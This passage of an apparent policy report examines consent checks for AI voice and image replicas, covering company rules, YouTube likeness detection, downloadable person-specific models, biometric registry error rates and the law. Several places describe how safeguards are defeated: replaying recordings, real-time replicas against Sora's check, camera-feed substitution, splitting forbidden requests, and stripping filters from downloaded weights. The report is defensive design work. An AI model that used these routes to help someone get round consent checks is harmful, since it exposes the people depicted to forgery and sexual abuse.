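| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | Researchers got past it by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of a set consent statement | The most effective check of the six |

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo over clones of their voices. A checkbox asking whether the company had permission would not have helped them, since Lovo has always maintained that it did. Six products are too few to estimate how common weak checks are across the market, and any of these companies may have changed its process since the test. The test does show that a live recording and a spoken statement prove different things. A live recording shows only that sound is reaching the microphone now. A statement that names the use is much harder to find in someone's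 old podcasts, although an attacker could generate one with a clone from a service with weaker checks.

Microsoft adds another step for custom voices that businesses build on its cloud service. The speaker records a sentence giving her name and acknowledging that the company will make a synthetic version of her voice. Software then compares that recording with the training audio to confirm both come from the same person. ElevenLabs has long asked for a short reading before it makes its higher-quality "professional" clones, while its instant clones needed only the ticked box. HeyGen and Synthesia, which make talking video avatars, require the person to appear on camera and consent.

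Video checks can fail too. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported in October 2025 that it had defeated Sora's identity check within 24 hours of the launch by using replicas of well-known people. The company has a commercial interest in showing that such checks are weak, but its attack is the same kind that Consumer Reports used on Resemble AI, with a generated face instead of a recorded voice.

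### Written rules on public figures and satire

The companies' own documents differ most on whether a user may depict someone famous without asking.

| Company and document | Rule on real people | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card for image generation, March 2025 | Users may depict adult public figures, who can ask OpenAI to block them | Opt-out |
| OpenAI, usage policies, 29 October 2025 | No realistic likeness without consent where it could confuse people about authenticity | Consent and deception combined |
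| OpenAI, Sora launch document, 30 September 2025 (product closed) | No living public figures without a cameo | Opt-in |
| Google, policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, 17 December 2024 | No deceptive impersonation; no intimate images without consent | Ban on harmful content |
| xAI, acceptable use policy, 2 January 2025 | No pornographic likenesses; no breach of privacy or publicity rights | Mostly a ban on harmful content |
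| Synthesia, ethics statement, undated | No avatar of anyone without explicit consent | Opt-in |

OpenAI has reversed its position on images. Its earlier image generator, DALL-E 3, was designed to refuse requests for public figures by name. The company now allows photorealistic pictures of politicians unless they opt out. But the opt-out has no exception for critics, so a mayor could use it to stop people from generating pictures that mock her, including ones that S. 4591 would protect as satire.

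A satirist who wants to make the video of the mayor thanking her city's potholes would get different answers from different companies. Google's policy should allow it if he discloses that the video is artificial, and Google may also make exceptions for artistic and educational work. OpenAI's usage policies should allow it if nobody could mistake it for a real speech. Synthesia would refuse, because its ban on unauthorised avatars explicitly includes satire of politicians and celebrities. That ban is defensible because Synthesia's customers mostly make training videos and the satirist can go elsewhere, but it would be a poor rule for every generator to adopt.

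ElevenLabs introduced a narrower restriction in early 2024, when it began blocking clones of certain political candidates' voices, starting with those in the American and British elections. A list of blocked voices stops the most obvious forgeries with little effort, but it doesn't protect a school board candidate whose voice the company has no reason to recognise.

How well a written rule works also depends on the software that applies it. xAI's policy would have forbidden many of the images that Grok made in January.

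### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube's likeness detection checks videos after they are published, so it works no matter which company's model made the replica. YouTube opened it to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, after a pilot with talent agency clients and well-known channels. A creator uploads a government identity document and a short video of her face. YouTube then scans new uploads for that face and shows her possible matches. She can request a video's removal, make a copyright claim if it uses her footage, or do nothing.

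YouTube reviews a matched video under its privacy rules before deciding whether to remove it. It considers whether the video is realistic, whether it is labeled, whether it is parody or satire, and whether it shows a public figure endorsing a product or committing a crime. The depicted person's lack of consent starts the process, but YouTube decides the outcome using something close to a harm test. The pothole video is therefore more likely to stay up than it would be under a simple right of removal.

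The system has obvious gaps. It searches only YouTube. It launched for faces but not voices, so it would have missed a song in a cloned voice with a still picture. The session singer with no channel of her own could not enrol. Anyone who does enrol has to give a large company her identity document and a face scan to find out what strangers have done with her face, and some people will reasonably refuse.

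### Models that anyone can download

All of these controls depend on a company that can refuse a request or remove a file. Anyone who downloads an image model can run it at home, switch off its filters and train it further on photographs of one person. This training produces a small add-on file, often called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which they can share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, analysed the descriptions and tags of models on two public sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. It identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, ranging from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the descriptions indicated that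 the model was for sexual images. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The download count does not measure images or victims, because one person may download a file several times and never use it, while another may make thousands of pictures from a single copy. The researchers also relied on what uploaders wrote, so they would have missed a file with an innocent name. The paper discloses that during the project Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which makes competing closed models.

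The sites' terms already prohibited many of these models. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that within weeks users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A site can delete its own copy of a model, but the woman it depicts cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or find out how many there are.

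## How to build a consent check

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can refuse a request before any image exists, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To decide which requests to refuse, the company needs a consent check, which is a set of steps for establishing that the depicted person agreed to a particular use. Suppose a producer asks a video generator for a clip of a singer performing a new song.

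### Who is in the request

The provider first has to work out whether the request involves a real person, because S. 4591 and the European ban on non-consensual intimate images protect only identifiable people. The producer might type the singer's name, upload her photograph or a recording of her voice, or describe her without naming her. Uploads are the easiest case, since the provider can treat every realistic face or voice as a real person's unless the user shows otherwise. A list of famous names will wrongly block an invented dentist who shares a footballer's name, and it will miss nicknames. A description without a name may still produce the singer's face, and only a check of the finished clip can catch that.

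The provider then has to identify the person depicted, because only she can authorise the use, but it often doesn't need her legal name. If the producer uploads a photograph, the provider can ask him to invite the woman in it and confirm that the woman who accepts has the same face. A name matters if he typed one, or if she is signing a commercial licence. This step fails if he invites an accomplice who looks like her, or if the photograph is too poor for a reliable comparison.

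### The live challenge

A live challenge gets the singer's agreement directly from her, as consent-based laws require, whereas a ticked box records only the producer's claim that she agreed. The challenge can also help to meet the European standard of "informed" and "explicit" consent.

The provider should send the challenge to the singer's own phone, not the producer's. She reads a plain description of the clip, says a sentence that names the use and includes a few random words, and turns her head when asked. Software compares her face and voice with the material the producer uploaded. The random words make old recordings useless, and the named use stops the producer from presenting her agreement to one clip as agreement to another.

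An attacker can still answer with a real-time replica of her, much as Reality Defender did against Sora. He might hold a screen up to the camera or, more effectively, use software that replaces the camera's feed with the fake. The provider can look for signs of both and require proof that the video came from the phone's own camera. For the riskiest uses, it can ask her to scan the chip in her passport, which contains a photograph digitally signed by the issuing government.

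A camera cannot detect a boyfriend standing behind the phone and telling the woman being filmed to agree. Waiting a day before the permission takes effect, and sending a cancellation link that only she receives, would help in some of these cases.

### A record that software can apply

The provider next records what the singer agreed to. She might let one producer make one song with specified lyrics, for her label's public channels, until the end of 2027. She might also exclude advertising, politics and sexual content, and require her approval of the final clip.

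With her signature, these details would meet S. 4591's requirements for a licence. Providers should keep such records even though the bill is not law, because a vague permission is hard for software to apply and hard to defend in court. The step fails if the app offers a single button marked "let others use my likeness". A better default would cover one requester and one project for a year, and let her extend it.

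### Checking the request and the result

The provider compares each proposed use with the record of consent. If the producer asks for a second song, the software should refuse or ask the singer. The legal question is whether she authorised this use, and her earlier consent to something else does not show that she did.

Users can get around the comparison by lying about their purpose or by splitting a forbidden request into harmless pieces. The producer could generate one clip of the singer saying "I support" and another of the singer saying a politician's name, then join them on his own computer. The provider can compare a request with the user's other recent requests, but it cannot see what the user does with the files.

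Before releasing the finished clip, the provider should also check it for nudity, for a recognisable person nobody requested, and for differences from the approved description. This can help meet the European ban's requirement of adequate safeguards. Under the bill before the U.S. Senate, voluntarily using a tool to remove or block content would not "alone confer actual knowledge" of a particular violation. This partly addresses the worry a company might have that looking for violations would give it the knowledge that makes it liable.

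### Provenance data

The provider should then attach provenance data, which records where a file came from. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and appears to users as "Content Credentials". The generator writes a statement of which tool made the clip and when, calculates a hash of the clip, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, and recalculate the hash to see whether the clip has changed.

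Attaching a credential to the file can help a provider meet the EU's duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable form. But a screenshot doesn't include the credential, and some platforms strip it from uploads. An invisible watermark in the picture or sound survives more kinds of copying, though a determined user may be able to remove it too. A missing credential therefore does not show that a video is genuine.

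Provenance data also does not show that the singer agreed. The provider could add a random reference number that lets a host check whether her permission is still in force, without putting her name in a file that could be shared anywhere.

### Withdrawal, complaint and appeal

When the singer withdraws, the provider should block new requests at once, delete unpublished drafts and tell the producer. If a company relies on consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Even if no law requires it, a provider can let people withdraw early from casual uses, and follow the contract for a film studio's paid licence.

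People without an account must be able to complain, because the victim of a replica may never have heard of the service. The form should ask for a link and an explanation, not a face scan. Reports of sexual images need their own urgent queue. A different employee should hear any appeal, whether from a user whose clip the provider blocked or from a depicted person whose complaint it rejected, and give written reasons. These procedures fail when a company employs too few reviewers, or when it accepts every complaint because that is cheaper than reading them.

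### One record or a million

This design checks a face against the record of the person who is supposed to have agreed. The alternative, a universal opt-out registry, would require far more comparisons because it would check every uploaded photograph against the stored faces of everyone who objects to replicas.

Face-recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers called a template. It scores the similarity of two templates and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly produce a match. We assume a rate of one in a million.

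If a random stranger takes the singer's challenge, the software compares the stranger's face with hers once, so the chance of a false match is one in a million. Suppose instead that a million people have joined the registry and a user uploads a photograph of a man who hasn't joined. The software has to reject all million entries, with a 0.999999 chance of rejecting each one correctly. If the comparisons are independent, its chance of rejecting them all is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one false match is about 63%.

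In general, for a false-match rate *p* and a registry of *N* people, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Records searched | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 (the consenting person's own) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests this software, estimates small risks by multiplying the rate by the number of records. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), with 20,000 records and a rate of one in 100,000, this shortcut gives 20% and the exact formula gives 18%. For the million-person registry, the shortcut gives 100%, which doesn't work as an estimate of the chance but does correctly give the average number of false matches per search, which is one.

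A registry operator could raise the match threshold. To reduce the risk of a false match to 1% with a million records, the operator would need a false-match rate of about one in 100 million. But a higher threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the registry.

If an opt-in check wrongly rejects the singer, she can try again, but if a registry search misses her, someone gets a replica of her even though she expressly objected. The registry also doesn't protect people who have never heard of it.

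### How real software performs

The 63% figure is a poor prediction for the best current products. NIST warns that the formula fails for some search software because not every developer builds a search from independent comparisons. Some adjust each score based on the whole database, which can keep false alarms roughly level as the database grows.

ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for people not in it produced a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests, including one with 12 million people. It also reported making over 40% fewer identification errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry, but did not give the error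 rates.

At one false alarm per 1,000 searches, a generator that received a million unregistered faces a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them. A large company could review that many by hand, so accuracy alone does not rule out a registry. But the agency's tests use photographs such as mugshots, visa portraits and border images. Users of a generator upload party snapshots, old scans and faces half-hidden by sunglasses, and software misses more matches when photographs are poor.

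Error rates also differ greatly between groups. NIST describes one algorithm with a nominal false-match rate of about one in 33,000. When it compared Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other, the rate was about one in 16,000. For Nigerian women over 65, it was about one in 72. If a registry that used this algorithm contained 100 Nigerian women over 65, another woman from the group would have about a 75% chance of a false match, again assuming independence. In an opt-in check, an impostor from the same group could pass about once in 72 attempts. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false-match rate.

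Results for one-to-one checks are more reassuring. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a 2026 update of a test with more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false-match rate of one in a million. At that rate, about one honest user in 93 would have to try again. A provider that buys a check should ask for that product's results. The Onfido algorithm from the identity company Entrust, for instance, ranked 178th on one measure in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

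Opt-in verification therefore scales better, mainly because each check stays the same size however many people join. A small registry could still be useful. A list of 10,000 people whom users often try to imitate would carry about a 1% risk of a false match at the assumed rate, and could help check finished clips.

### The privacy cost of storing faces and voices

Either system can create a database worth stealing. A person can change a stolen password but not her face, and a stolen voice sample could help someone clone her voice.

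Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints. A company must tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. It must also publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other injury. A company that negligently scanned 100,000 people without releases could face claims of $100 million.

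Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies. For a consent check, the most useful exception is explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, so a provider should offer people who refuse a face scan another method, such as a video call with an employee.

These laws create a problem for the opt-out registry. Its members can agree to the storage of their own templates, but the software must also scan the faces of strangers in uploaded photographs, without their agreement, to find out whether they are members. An opt-in provider can detect that a photograph contains a face without identifying the person, send the invitation, and make a template only after the person accepts. If the producer has uploaded a picture of the wrong person, the provider will still briefly scan someone who never agreed.

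American law on such brief scans is unsettled. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois act did not cover the "face signatures" Facebook made from photographs of non-users, because the signatures could not identify anyone. A registry makes its templates to identify people, so its operator would have trouble relying on that ruling.

It is safest not to build a database of face templates. The singer's phone could compare her face with the uploaded photograph and send back only a signed result, if the provider can trust the app. Otherwise, the provider can delete the template after the challenge and let her log in later with a key stored on her phone. The provider should keep her signed permission, which does not need to contain a template, for longer, because S. 4591 would allow claims up to three years after someone discovers, or should have discovered,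 a violation.

Once the provider deletes her template, it can no longer search new clips for her face. She should be able to choose whether to let the provider keep the template so that it can continue searching.

### Groups, children, estates, agents and look-alikes

A group photograph needs permission from everyone who remains recognisable. If five friends have each agreed, the software compares their faces with their records at most 25 times, with a false-match risk of no more than one in 40,000. If it searched the million-person registry for five unregistered faces, the chance of at least one false match would exceed 99%. If one friend does not answer, the generator can blur her face or replace it with an invented one.

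A parent's click is not enough consent for a public replica of a child. S. 4591 would require a court to approve a minor's licence, so a provider should refuse to publish a realistic replica of a child without that approval or a union contract that covers it. A private birthday video for the child's grandparents would need neither, because the bill covers only replicas made available to the public. Software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an adult by appearance, so the provider should ask for proof of age when the person's age would affect its decision. It must refuse to make sexual images of children, regardless of who has consented.

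A dead person cannot take a live challenge, so the provider has to check documents. The bill before the U.S. Senate would create a public online directory of rights that heirs have registered with the Copyright Office. Registration would normally be voluntary for the first ten years after death, so a missing entry would not prove that nobody holds the right. The provider should ask for proof that the person giving permission is the executor or has a signed transfer. It should also ask for any wishes the dead person left. If two heirs disagree, the provider should wait until they agree or a court decides.

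Agents often handle a performer's contracts, but the committee's version of S. 4591 no longer lets a representative sign for a living adult unless a union agreement governs the licence. An agent should therefore be able to negotiate the terms and prepare the record, but the performer should complete the challenge personally. This takes the performer a few minutes and stops a dismissed agent from licensing her face.

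Look-alikes can license their own faces. A woman who resembles the singer may appear in a clip as herself, but not under the singer's name or with a clone of the singer's voice. Face comparison can fail to tell identical twins apart, so in those cases the provider has to rely on names, voices and context. The provider should also log how each synthetic character was created, because a log without the singer's name or photograph would be good evidence that a resemblance was coincidental.

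### When the video has already spread

If the singer withdraws consent after a million people have seen the clip, the provider can stop new versions but cannot retrieve the old ones. She may also have no right to have them removed, because S. 4591 would let a licensed replica stay in use after the licence ended. The app should tell her this before she agrees.

If the clip broke the terms or she never agreed, the provider should remove it from its own service and block matching uploads. The bill requires digital fingerprints to make a mistaken match practically impossible. Face recognition falls far short of that standard, but the standard applies only to copies of one file, not to everything that shows her face. The provider can also give her the original file, its fingerprint and a statement that no permission exists, so she can complain to other sites without proving her case again each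 time.

### A separate route for satire and news

A mayor would never complete a live challenge to approve a satirical video in which she thanks her city's potholes. If consent were the only way to get a replica, she could veto satire that S. 4591 expressly allows. Providers therefore need a second route that does not require her permission.

A user on this route would name the public figure, describe the joke or news item, and explain how it relates to that person's public role. A reviewer would ask whether an ordinary viewer could take the video for a real recording and, if so, whether a label would solve the problem. The route would exclude sexual images, advertisements for unrelated products, and false instructions about voting or safety. It should be open to anyone, because requiring a press card would favour large newsrooms over local bloggers. Reviewers should decide within a day,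 so that election satire can appear before the vote.

Forgers will claim that their work is satire. The provider can require a verified account for satire requests and keep provenance data in the file, but somebody may still crop the label out of an approved video. Verification can also endanger satirists, who may have good reason to fear the officials they mock, so the provider should store their identities separately and disclose them only when the law requires it.

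Reviewers may also refuse jokes because they dislike the politics, or because the target is their own chief executive. As a safeguard, the company could show a second reviewer the same request with the name of a comparable politician from another party. If the two decisions differ, a third person should look at both. Publishing the number of refusals, with reasons, would let outsiders spot a pattern. The satirist would still have no legal right to the service, since an American company can generally decline to make a video it dislikes.

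### Hosted products, programming interfaces and downloads

How much of the design a provider can enforce depends on how it offers the model. In a hosted product, users work in the provider's app. With a programming interface, another company's software sends requests to the provider's servers. With downloadable weights, users download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it themselves.

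| Step | Hosted product | Programming interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify a person | Yes | Yes, from what the customer's software sends | No |
| Live challenge | Yes | Yes, if each request needs proof of a completed challenge | No |
| Record and request comparison | Yes | Yes, though the customer may misstate the purpose | No |
| Output check | Yes | Yes, before the file leaves the server | Only with software that users can remove |
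| Provenance data | Yes | Yes, but the customer can strip it | Sometimes, through a watermark trained into the model |
| Withdrawal | Stops new clips | Stops new clips; the customer keeps old files | No |

A careless provider's consent check is weakest at the programming interface, where the provider can write "customers must obtain consent" into its terms and never check whether they do. A stricter provider would issue a token, a short code that stands for one person's permission, after each live challenge. It would reject any request to depict a real person without a valid token, unless the request came through a separate route for satire and news. If the person withdrew consent, their token would stop working in every customer's app at once.

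A company that releases a model's weights has to act before the release. It can remove sexual images from the training data, test how easily the model reproduces named people, and withhold the model if it does so too easily. These measures make abuse harder, but users can undo much of this by training the model further.

### Minimum controls by risk

A sexual image justifies every step of the check, but requiring a passport scan for a private picture of a friend on a horse would be excessive. The table separates legal duties in force in December 2026 from recommendations. The middle column includes no duties from S. 4591 because Congress has not passed it.

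| Use | Legally required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Any realistic output | EU: machine-readable marking | Signed provenance data and a watermark everywhere; a complaint form open to all |
| Any stored face or voice template | Illinois: notice, written release and deletion schedule. EU: usually explicit consent | Comparison on the user's phone or prompt deletion; an alternative to the scan |
| Private, non-sexual replica of an adult | China: prompt users who edit a face or voice to get the person's separate consent | User's declaration; nudity filter; no public sharing until the person confirms |
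| Published or commercial replica | New York: advertisers need written consent. EU: professional users must disclose deepfakes | Live challenge; specific signed record; checks of each request and result |
| Satire or news about a public figure | EU: disclosure by professional users, lighter for evident satire | Separate route with review in a day, written reasons and appeal |
| Intimate image of an adult | EU: adequate safeguards against images made without explicit consent. England and Wales: suppliers of tools for such images need proof of all reasonable steps. US: platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Refusal unless everyone shown passes a live challenge for that image |
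| Sexual image of a child | Criminal law forbids it | Refusal in every case, with checks of both uploads and results |
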